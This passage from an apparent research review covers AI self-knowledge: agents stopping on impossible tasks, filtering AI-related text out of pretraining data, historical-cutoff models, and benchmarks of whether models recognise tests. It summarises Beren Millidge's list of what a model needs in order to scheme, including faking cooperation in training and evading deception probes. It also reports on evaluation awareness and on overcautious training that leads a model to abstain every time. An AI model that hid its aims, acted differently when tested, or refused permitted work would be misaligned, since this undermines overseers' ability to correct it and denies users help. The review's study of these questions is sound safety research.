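An agent can recognise that a task is impossible and carry on regardless. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered ordinary command-line tasks so that the right response was to stop, for example by asking the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent, which ran GPT-5.5, identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%). The full standard also required it to abandon the task formally, give the right reason and not make up a result, and it met that standard in only 26 tasks (40.6%). The test concerns judgement about the task more than about the agent's skill, but it shows how much value an agent can lose by not acting correctly on a limit it has recognised.

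Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the agent's prompts and surrounding software without retraining the model. They first selected the version that was best at stopping when it should on a retailer's customer-service tasks. On new tasks, this version stopped correctly no more often than the original (8 of 32), and its success rate on possible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A separate search that also rewarded completing possible tasks kept that rate at 59.4%. Each figure comes from one run of 32 tasks, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, the drop from 19 successes to nine is large enough to justify checking performance on ordinary tasks when improving a self-knowledge score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a more extreme failure, in which training a model with the option to abstain can lead it to abstain every time.

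Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, did not make this check. Their method trains self-knowledge directly. A model generates tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so a six-to-two split gives 0.75. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to increase this reward, and the cycle repeats up to 30 times. Filters remove near-duplicates, garbled tasks and tasks containing words such as "video" that would make agreement too easy.

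Kale and Dhami measured how consistently each of two small models judged tasks it had generated, and how well it identified answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a public dataset. The second measure is an F1 score, which combines how many of the relevant questions a model finds with how often its labels are right.

| Model | Consistency before training | Best consistency | SelfAware F1 before training | Best F1 |
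|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 43.1% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% | 48.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 28% is relative to Llama's starting score, and the absolute gain is 9.6 percentage points. Neither test compares the model's judgements with whether it can do ordinary work. The reward has the same weakness, because a model that wrongly calls a task feasible eight times out of eight gets the maximum reward. One published example of an "infeasible" task is to provide a way to extract social security numbers from customers' emails. Qwen may well be able to do this but should refuse, so the training seems to confuse what a model can do with what it is willing to do. SelfAware does provide an outside check, but nobody could answer many of its unanswerable questions, so a model needs little knowledge of its own limits to recognise them.

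Kale and Dhami did not test the models on mathematics, coding or any other ordinary task before and after training. KnowRL is therefore evidence that training can raise self-knowledge scores in small models, but not that higher scores improve performance or leave it unharmed.

Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measured performance on programming and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. An agent discovers these problems only as it works, and can ask a person about them. When leading models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, none recovered more than a fraction of the performance they achieved with complete information. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions improved both its requests for help and the share of tasks it completed, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task. Better judgement about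 when to ask improved the work here, but part of that judgement was about whether the instructions were complete, rather than about the model's own ability.

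## Removing text about AI from the training data

Models tested in experiments on dates, budgets or confidence have already been trained on a lot of text about AI. Deleting a line from the prompt doesn't change what a model learned from that text. A developer who wants a model to know little about itself could instead remove the text before training, so the model never learns from it.

### The proposal

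Beren (2023), in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, proposed removing research on machine learning and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) from the training data. The blog post, dated May 28, 2023, also appears on the forum LessWrong as *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. Its author, Beren Millidge, is a cofounder of the AI company Zyphra. He was previously head of research at Conjecture and a cofounder of Apollo Research, which both work on AI safety.

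Beren starts by listing what a model would have to know to scheme. To pretend to cooperate during training, it must know that it is an AI in training, how the training algorithm works, roughly how its own network is built, how training differs from later use, and what its overseers reward. To pass tests as well, it must know that people would stop it if they saw its real aims, that most situations it meets are probably tests, and how researchers look inside networks for signs of deception. Beren thinks a model could work out most of this from the open web, but not if the relevant text were removed from its training data. His simplest proposal is to remove LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv, which he guesses would eliminate about 80% of the relevant material.

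He suggests that developers might get "large safety gains at almost no general capability cost". He had no experiment to support this, but reasons that the text is a tiny part of a dataset of trillions of tokens. He is more confident about removing the forums than the machine-learning papers, because training on code seems to improve general reasoning and papers might do the same. He would accept a noticeable loss in capability.

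Beren also answers three other objections. The first is that some alignment plans rely on AI research assistants, which would need to have read the alignment research. He would train the model without that research, check that the model is safe, and only then train it on the research, under close monitoring. Even these assistants would never see the exact tests that developers use on them. The second objection is that developers are running short of good text. Beren replies that they already discard plenty of it for reasons such as copyright. The third is that a superintelligent model could infer whatever is missing. Beren concedes that this may be true, but he thinks the filter would probably still have some effect.

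In the LessWrong comments, one reader said that removing entire sites was too crude and suggested having GPT-4 search for narrow topics, such as how developers will test models for deception. Beren agreed that his version was the broadest and crudest one that would work. A narrow filter should also discard less of the useful training data, since very little of the machine-learning literature is about catching a deceptive model. Another reader proposed a benchmark of how much a model knows about alignment. Developers would need something like it to check that a filter had worked.

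### What filtering cost in practice

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They mainly studied whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly, and they measured general performance as a side check. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. One model was trained on all of this text, and another on a version with most of the discussion of AI removed.

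The filter removes any document that contains one of 221 terms, such as "OpenAI", "RLHF", "transformer" or "Skynet". If a document contains none of these but mentions "AI" or "robot", the filter removes it only if it also contains a word from a second list, such as "dangerous", "deceives" or "goals". Documents that mention AI neutrally therefore often stay in the training data, and Tice and colleagues say the filtered model keeps basic knowledge of AI.

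The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the later text. The researchers replaced what they removed by repeating documents they had kept, so that both models trained on the same number of tokens. They wanted to catch nearly all text about AI and accepted that the filter would also flag many documents that weren't about it. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on networking with people. The true share of text about AI is presumably well below 9%.

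Both models then went through identical chat training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. These were their scores afterwards:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.35 | 0.35 |
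| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA | recall of facts | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE | the letters within words | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The average fell by about 1.4 points, and half of that came from CUTE. Text about AI has no obvious connection with spelling, so the CUTE result looks like chance. All five scores that changed went down, but five coin flips would also all land the same way one time in 16.

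There was only one training run per condition, because each run took about 20,000 hours of GPU time, or roughly $35,000. The study's other models still give some idea of the noise. One of them trained on unfiltered text plus made-up documents about misaligned AI, and it scored 0.26 on CUTE, lower than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues also trained three more pairs of models, adding made-up documents about well-behaved AI to both filtered and unfiltered text at different stages. These are the averages over the seven benchmarks, calculated from the published, rounded scores:

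| When the documents were added | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.493 | 0.479 |
| Throughout training | 0.447 | 0.467 |
| During the last 50 billion tokens | 0.471 | 0.484 |
| In a billion tokens of extra training | 0.474 | 0.477 |

The filtered model did better in all three additional pairs. Over the four pairs, filtering appears to raise the average score by half a point. The models in the last two rows seem to share most of their training with those in the first, so the pairs are not independent, and the gain is no more trustworthy than the original loss. But if removing a tenth of the documents seriously damaged these seven abilities, the damage would probably have shown up in more than one pair.

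### What the benchmarks could not show

None of the seven benchmarks tests self-knowledge, since they never require a model to say what it is, decline a task it would fail, or keep track of a budget. The experiment therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how much removing so much text harms unrelated abilities, but not of how much a lack of self-knowledge harms task performance.

The published tests did not ask the filtered model about AI or itself, so it is also unclear how little it knew about either. Other results suggest indirectly that the filter changed something. Before chat training, the researchers gave the models scenarios in which an AI chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On personality questions addressed to an AI, the filtered model's answers stayed closer to random guessing,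 which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

Chat training may then have restored much of what the filter removed. The training conversations included about 300,000 from WildChat, a collection of real users' exchanges with ChatGPT, which presumably contain many statements by an assistant about being an AI. Another 69 examples are labeled "Hardcoded", which in this family of datasets usually means stock answers about a model's name and maker. The gap in misaligned choices shrank from about 14 points to 10 when the prompt called the model an AI assistant, and to 4 when it did not. To keep a model from learning about AI, a developer would also have to filter the chat data, which was not done here.

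The models were also too small for the tasks where self-knowledge should matter most. Tice and colleagues note that models of this size can't handle long tasks with tools, so they can't be used to test whether an agent that knows little about AI systems plans worse or accepts more work it can't do. The unfiltered model scored 0.35 on GSM8K, while OLMo 3 7B, an open model of similar size, scored 0.86.

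Another of the study's results seems to weaken Beren's argument that the removed text is only a small part of the data. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model on a billion extra tokens, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI, its rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 1%. Those documents made up less than 0.1% of its total training data. The rate fell just as far on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The average on the seven benchmarks, measured after chat training, was only about two points lower than without the extra training. A very small amount of text can evidently change a model's behavior greatly on the subject it covers while hardly affecting unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. The small share of AI text in the data is therefore a fair reason to expect little loss on unrelated tasks, but it is almost no help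 in predicting the loss on tasks that concern AI.

A large loss is most likely on machine-learning work. A model that has never read a paper about neural networks should be worse at training them, finding a bug in a training run, or writing a program that calls a language model. The seven benchmarks include none of these tasks. A better experiment would first confirm with a quiz that the filtered model knows less about AI, then compare the two models on machine-learning engineering, choosing which tasks to accept, and ordinary work. Neither model's chat data would include information about what the model is.

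Tice and colleagues do not think broad filtering is worth the trouble for their own purposes. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, and combining the two brought little further benefit. They do see a case for removing particular material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model tell when someone is watching. The LessWrong reader had suggested a similar narrow filter.

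### Removing knowledge of weapons

Researchers have tested narrow filters more thoroughly on knowledge of weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to train models that lacked the background knowledge needed for biological weapons. They used the same model size and the same kind of web data as Tice and colleagues, whose unfiltered model started from the *Deep Ignorance* baseline. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The stronger version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the weaker version, a small neural network reviewed the documents flagged in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back.

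The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about this material when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on unrelated abilities, but a companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the stronger filter slightly lowered MMLU scores. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, the filtered models still knew less than the baseline.

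Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did similar work at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small language model to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance: (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33. Scores on code, prose, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge did not drop significantly, but a filter that leaves two thirds of the advantage in place can be expected to have little effect on other abilities.

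When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, they mainly hurt the model in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to what they were removing. If the same happens when filtering text about AI, it would mainly hurt the model in machine learning and related programming, which are far more valuable to an AI company than the details of pathogens. The team suggests filtering out AI research that describes effective ways for a model to deceive or sabotage, but has not reported doing so.

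More precise filters may reduce the damage to neighbouring subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as the test subject. This weakened medical ability as much as document filtering did, but harmed other abilities less. The filter also became more effective as models grew. With it, the largest models would need about 7,000 times as much computing to reach a given level of medical ability as without filtering. This gives some reason to expect that the results of small experiments would carry over to larger models, although even the largest models tested may be well below the size of current commercial ones.

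### Giving the knowledge back in the prompt

A model can use knowledge that is missing from its training data if the prompt supplies it. Deep Ignorance tested this with multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model did little better than chance when it answered from memory, but it scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract.

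O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a weakness, since anyone with a search tool could undo the filter. Carlsmith pointed out that an assistant with a browser could look up AI training in the same way. But the result also suggests that filtering could reduce performance only slightly where the developer is willing to give the model the missing facts. The developer could use the system prompt to tell a filtered model that it is an AI assistant, what tools it has and what it tends to get wrong, without describing how it is tested. For biology, EleutherAI similarly suggests databases of sensitive material that only trusted users' models can search. Beren's research assistants could get alignment papers the same way, without further training.

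It is unclear how well this would work for self-knowledge. A model can answer a question about an abstract by doing little more than reading it, but it may have to apply a fact about itself to hundreds of decisions over a long task. Van Adrichem and colleagues' models could state a given year without writing as if it were that year. Similarly, a filtered model might state that it is an AI with a limited memory and still plan as if it were a person.

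### Models trained only on old text

A few research groups have gone much further and trained models on text from before computers existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. That text contains no machine-learning papers, science fiction about rogue computers or chatbot transcripts. Its creators also trained a modern counterpart on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computing.

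Talkie did worse than its twin on average. Leaving out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on core language understanding and on work with numbers. Removing everything written after 1930 also removes text about AI, so knowledge of AI can contribute very little to those two abilities unless the rest of the modern text lowers scores, which seems unlikely. This test is stricter than a keyword filter because hardly any text about AI can have slipped through.

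On other tasks, the gap between Talkie and its twin doesn't measure how much knowledge of AI helps, because Talkie also lacks much other knowledge. It was far worse than its twin at writing Python, probably because it had never seen any code in training. After seeing several example programs, it could solve only problems that needed one line or a small change to an example, such as swapping a plus sign for a minus sign to turn an encoder into a decoder. Its training text is also full of scanning errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on machine-scanned old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning.

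TypewriterLM has an even earlier cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, which it read about two and a half times. They compared it with other models on school science (ARC) and on choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag). The scores are percentages, and guessing gives about 25%:

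| Model | Text ends | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Talkie scored higher than GPT-2 XL, an early model trained on web text, on all three tests, although it has about eight times as many parameters. Both historical models scored far below the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Part of that gap comes from the style of the questions. Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions on timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which narrowed the gap from 30 points to 14, although the rewritten set covered fewer of the questions.

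In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people talk to either Talkie, a historical model with a 1930 cutoff, or GPT-5.5, to see whether the conversation changed their views of the past. They note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the models' knowledge of later events, but also from their size, training methods or the quality of their training text. This problem is worse for a comparison meant to isolate knowledge of AI, because AI is only a small part of what happened after 1930.

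Some facts from after the cutoff date still got into the historical models' training data, even though a date is a much clearer boundary than "text about AI". Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the filter used the year a journal first appeared, and some journals that began before 1913 were still running decades later. Such leaks were rare. When Luo and colleagues asked about more than a thousand events after each model's cutoff, Talkie's answers showed real knowledge of 0.9% of them and TypewriterLM's of at most 0.6%. Even rare leaks may be too many for text about AI, because a model could learn from a single sentence that developers test it before release.

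Chat training also reintroduced modern influences. Levine and colleagues took Talkie's first example conversations from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but later had Claude models grade its answers and talk with it. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Over the same stage, Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, so a model can learn to act as an assistant without having read about one. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose example answers could use only words from the old source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". It followed instructions roughly as well as other historical models, though one of its two versions did clearly worse than Talkie. A developer could use the same method to keep statements about AI out of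 an assistant's chat training.

### Asking a model to forget

Telling an ordinary model to act as if it lacked the knowledge would take much less compute than training one without it, but in Li and colleagues' forecasting experiment this closed only about half of the gap. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested how often three models changed their answers appropriately when told to assume an earlier knowledge cutoff. They did so 82.5% of the time for plain facts, such as who was president, and 70.0% for the meanings of words, but only 19.2% when the event they were supposed to forget affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, but models tended to answer 2021, the year to which the pandemic delayed the games. Self-knowledge often affects answers in the same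 indirect way, for instance when a model guesses which tasks it can do.

Models that reason before answering did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70–72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48–53%, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead improved the prompt by having the model first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years. This raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers on the indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%, while just telling it to think step by step cut the rate to 25.1%.

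The rates depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of indirect questions in the original study and on 56.7% in the later one, which used the same basic instruction on a narrower selection of questions. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes failed even in the easiest case, in which Asai and colleagues asked it whether 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. It correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% of the time with the best prompt.

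## Do self-knowledge scores rise with capability and chat training?

Training a model without text about AI is expensive, so researchers more often compare existing models. They test whether models with higher scores on general benchmarks also score higher on self-knowledge, and whether self-knowledge scores rise after a base model is trained as a chat assistant. If scores do rise, whatever the cause, it would be harder to keep later models unaware of their situation.

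Much of this work uses the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 set of questions about what models know of themselves and their circumstances. *As a Language Model* reports that base models scored above chance on it and that chat-trained models scored noticeably higher. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the scores correlated moderately with MMLU scores, which casts doubt on whether the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. Models may answer some of the questions correctly just because they are good at exam questions in general.

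Different kinds of self-knowledge don't always improve together. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour. The model's score on one closely related part of the dataset, predicting its own tokens, rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but its overall score was 0.48, compared with 0.49 for a version with different training.

### What AwarenessBench counts as awareness

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14,381 items covering 15 abilities. The abilities fall into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Scores ran from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and larger and newer models generally did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (64.2) and GPT-5 with reasoning (63.6). The newest models tested date from August 2025.

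Much of the overall score doesn't measure self-knowledge. The social questions ask, for example, where one character thinks another believes an object is. "Situational awareness" here has four parts: causal reasoning, planning how to rearrange coloured blocks, recognising misuse, and judging whether a text comes from training, testing or real use. Only the last is clearly about the model's own situation.

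The four situational parts, including social awareness, make up 44% of the overall score. Planning scores ranged from 27%, about chance, to 98%. A model that improved by that much only in planning would gain more than four points overall, about a fifth of the gap between the worst and best models.

One of the self-awareness tests comes closer to what an agent needs. A model answers 453 very hard exam questions and says, in a separate exchange, whether it can answer each one. It earns a point for saying yes to a question it got right or no to one it got wrong. But a model that always says yes gets a score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise with capability even if its self-knowledge did not improve.

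Random yes-or-no answers would score 50%. Of the 18 models, 13 scored below that in an appendix table whose self-awareness column appears to contain only this test. The highest score was 66%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53%.

Two abilities got worse as the overall score rose. One was giving the same answer when asked a personal question ten times, such as the model's favourite flavour of ice cream. Consistent answers here don't show self-knowledge, because the model has no favourite flavour to know about. The other was listing which of the given facts the model had used to solve a problem. The researchers scored this only on problems the model had solved, so stronger models were probably scored on harder problems, which could explain the decline.

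Compared with people, models did worst on questions about themselves. The weakest of three human groups beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, while the median model beat the best group on social and situational awareness. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers assumed that everyone would recognise their own writing perfectly after three people did so in a pilot.

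Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that awareness is distinct from general capability. They compared models' awareness scores with their GPQA scores and their Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In their main example, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have nearly identical Arena ratings but awareness scores 24.2 points apart. That can't be the gap in overall scores, since all 18 models lie within 20.3 points of each other. In the appendix table, which covers 11 of the 15 abilities, the gap is 17.0 points. This is still large, but the researchers chose the pair for its large gap, and Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in a conversation.

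### Knowing when to use a tool

An agent saves time and money if it knows when it can do without its tools. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested this knowledge with KAware, a set of 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 need tools throughout, 398 need none (such as translating or summarising a text), and 368 need tools for only some parts. Each model first lists the tools a task needs, without using any, and then does the task with tools available.

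The researchers compare the tools a model lists, and the tools it actually uses, to an answer key. Each score is the number of tools that appear in both the model's set and the key, divided by the number that appear in either. If a is a model's average score for listing tools and b its average for using them, its self-awareness score is 2ab/(a + b), which is low whenever either average is low.

The paper's abstract reports a strong correlation between self-awareness and task success. The correlation calculated from the published results for 18 models is 0.99 on tasks that need tools throughout, 0.64 on mixed tasks and −0.67 on tasks that need none. The 0.99 correlation is unsurprising because an agent that fails to call a necessary tool will usually fail the task.

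On tasks that needed no tool, Alibaba's Qwen3-max passed 95.98% but had a self-awareness score of 15.52. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the model correctly listed no tools (13.32% of tasks) and how often it used none (18.59%). An unnecessary call wastes time and money but doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong, so an agent can do well at a task while judging its needs badly. The weak correlation Lin and colleagues found between task success and budget estimates also suggests this.

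The negative correlation doesn't mean that self-awareness hurts performance. Seven models passed 59–61% of the tasks that needed no tool, and the other eleven passed 83–96%. GPT-5 passed 61%, barely more than the much older GPT-4o. The gap between the two groups looks more like a difference in how the researchers ran or graded the models than a difference in ability. Among the eleven higher-scoring models, the correlation is about −0.37, which could easily be due to chance.

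The test also requires little knowledge of any particular model. The answer key is the same for all 18 models and depends on whether a tool provides something language models in general lack, such as live data or access to private records.

### Does reasoning help?

Li, Yue and colleagues say that reasoning models have better self-awareness than models that answer directly. Their example is a gain of 9.3 points for Gemini 3, but this compares Gemini 3 Flash with the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Three other pairs are closer to a fair test. These are their self-awareness scores without and with reasoning:

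| Model | Tools needed throughout | Mixed | No tool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.6 → 97.3 | 47.6 → 58.6 | 25.7 → 21.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5 → 97.4 | 48.2 → 49.5 | 13.7 → 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6 → 97.3 | 51.1 → 53.4 | 28.1 → 28.7 |

The two largest gains are hard to interpret because some tasks seem to be missing. The percentages for Claude with reasoning are consistent with 194 mixed tasks, not 368, and those for Qwen3-235B with reasoning are consistent with 255 tasks that needed tools, not 310. If the missing tasks were failed runs, the gains are overstated. Even if Qwen3-235B failed all 55 of its missing tasks, its pass rate on tasks that needed tools would still have risen from 64% to 81%.

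On tasks that needed no tool, reasoning made two of the models better at saying that none was needed but worse at acting on it. With reasoning, Claude correctly listed no tools for 45% of the tasks, up from 29%, but the share on which it used none fell from 23% to 14%. For Qwen3-235B, the share on which it used none fell from 45% to 19%. Its self-awareness score still rose, because its score for listing tools went from only 8% to 25%. A company paying for each tool call would have been better off with Qwen3-235B without reasoning, despite its lower self-awareness score.

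AwarenessBench also compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on and off. Its average score across the 11 abilities in the appendix table was 50.1 with reasoning and 50.9 without. On the test of whether it knew which exam questions it could answer, it scored 56% with reasoning and 66% without.

### Recognising a test as models grow

Some of the strongest claims about model size concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports that this ability scales with model size as a power law. The study used linear probes to look for signs of the distinction in each model's internal activity, rather than asking the models whether they were being tested.

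A researcher builds a probe by recording a model's internal activity on prompts that suggest a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activity lies along it. Chaudhary and colleagues tested their probes on 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset. They measured how well the scores separated tests from ordinary use, using the same scale as discriminatory power, where 0.5 is chance.

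If A is a model's result on this scale and N its number of parameters, a power law means that

|A − 0.5| = a · N^b,

where a and b are constants. If b were 0.1, for example, a model ten times as large would be 26% further from chance. The paper draws a smooth trend line through its results but gives no value for b.

The evidence for the law is weak. The stated sample is 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but the paper names only ten outside the Qwen family, and among those ten only Gemma 3 comes in more than two sizes. The researchers left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis because its results were unusual and the models might have seen test data in training. Qwen's results, which appear in an appendix, do not rise with size. The researchers kept the largest Gemma 3 model in the main analysis, although it had a similar oddity, with its best probe in an unusually early layer. The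 analysis also keeps only each model's best layer. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to get a high score by luck.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested the claim on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2, using the same 400 questions. Manek also asked each model directly whether a text came from a test or from real use.

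| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Neither family follows a power law. Qwen's probe results rise, fall and partly recover, while Gemma's fall steadily. The smallest Gemma model also gave by far the most correct answers when asked, and the largest did no better than guessing. With 400 questions, chance could move each percentage by about five points, far less than Gemma's 26-point drop. The highest probe result, 0.873, came from a Llama 3.2 model with only a billion parameters, which also scored close to guessing when asked.

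Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the questions, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out. His results rule out a law that holds for every model family, though scores could still rise within Gemma 3, which he didn't test. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had the best probe in its family but gave the fewest correct answers, so a strong probe result doesn't mean the model can use the information.

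In a wider comparison, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open models could judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. Discriminatory power rose slightly with size, by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase, and models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Turning reasoning on or off changed the results of the Qwen3 models by less than 0.015.

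All these models are open, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the leading commercial models, whose growing ability to recognise tests worries safety researchers.

### Knowledge of AI in general

A model that predicts its own behaviour better may simply know more about AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by comparing six small and mid-sized models with three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On four evaluations, when the models saw just a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the leading models. The 95% interval, −0.12 to 0.17, allows for a modest improvement. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.36 for the leading models and 0.32 for the others.

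The leading models' predictions about themselves also matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched the leading models' own behaviour. When the models saw the exact questions, reasoning improved two of the three models' predictions about themselves, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. More capable models may well be better at working out how an AI assistant would respond to a question, without knowing any more about how they differ from other assistants. This could also help explain why the more capable Claude models that Barkan and colleagues tested were less overconfident, since a model can become less overconfident by learning how often AI systems in general fail.

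An operator deciding which tasks to give a model could learn more from other models' test scores than from asking it. On Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of plain ability, models that saw the exact questions predicted which subjects they would do well in with a correlation of 0.43, while the other models' average results predicted this with a correlation of 0.83.

Models also showed no special insight into themselves when given records of their own past behaviour. Across the evaluations, they predicted the rest of their behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted it with a correlation of 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some of the models' predictions about themselves, but it also changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly described the models as they were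 before training.

### What chat training adds

The evidence on chat training is limited. Several papers compare base models with their chat-trained versions, but they measure how models describe themselves or whether they recognise that they are being tested, not whether self-knowledge improves task performance.

Chat training had a larger effect than model size in Nayan and colleagues' experiment. It raised discriminatory power by 0.05 to 0.17, with the largest gains for Gemma 2 9B (0.17) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.15). But most test questions look different from ordinary requests, so a model can score well by detecting the format. The researchers therefore also used 5,733 prompts that combined each format with each purpose, including real requests written like benchmark questions and tests written casually.

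On these prompts, chat-trained Gemma's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama's from 0.644 to 0.491. Both lower scores are close to chance and about the same as the base versions scored on the original conversations. At least for these two models, chat training seems to have taught them what a benchmark question looks like, or how to answer when asked about one, without helping them tell a test from real use.

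Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tracked the change through training in two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers release versions from several stages. Probes on the base models could already distinguish tests from real use. The probes did better after the first stage of chat training, in which a model learns from example conversations, and changed little after that. The format of the prompts may have helped here too, because the ordinary prompts came from real chats and the tests came from benchmarks.

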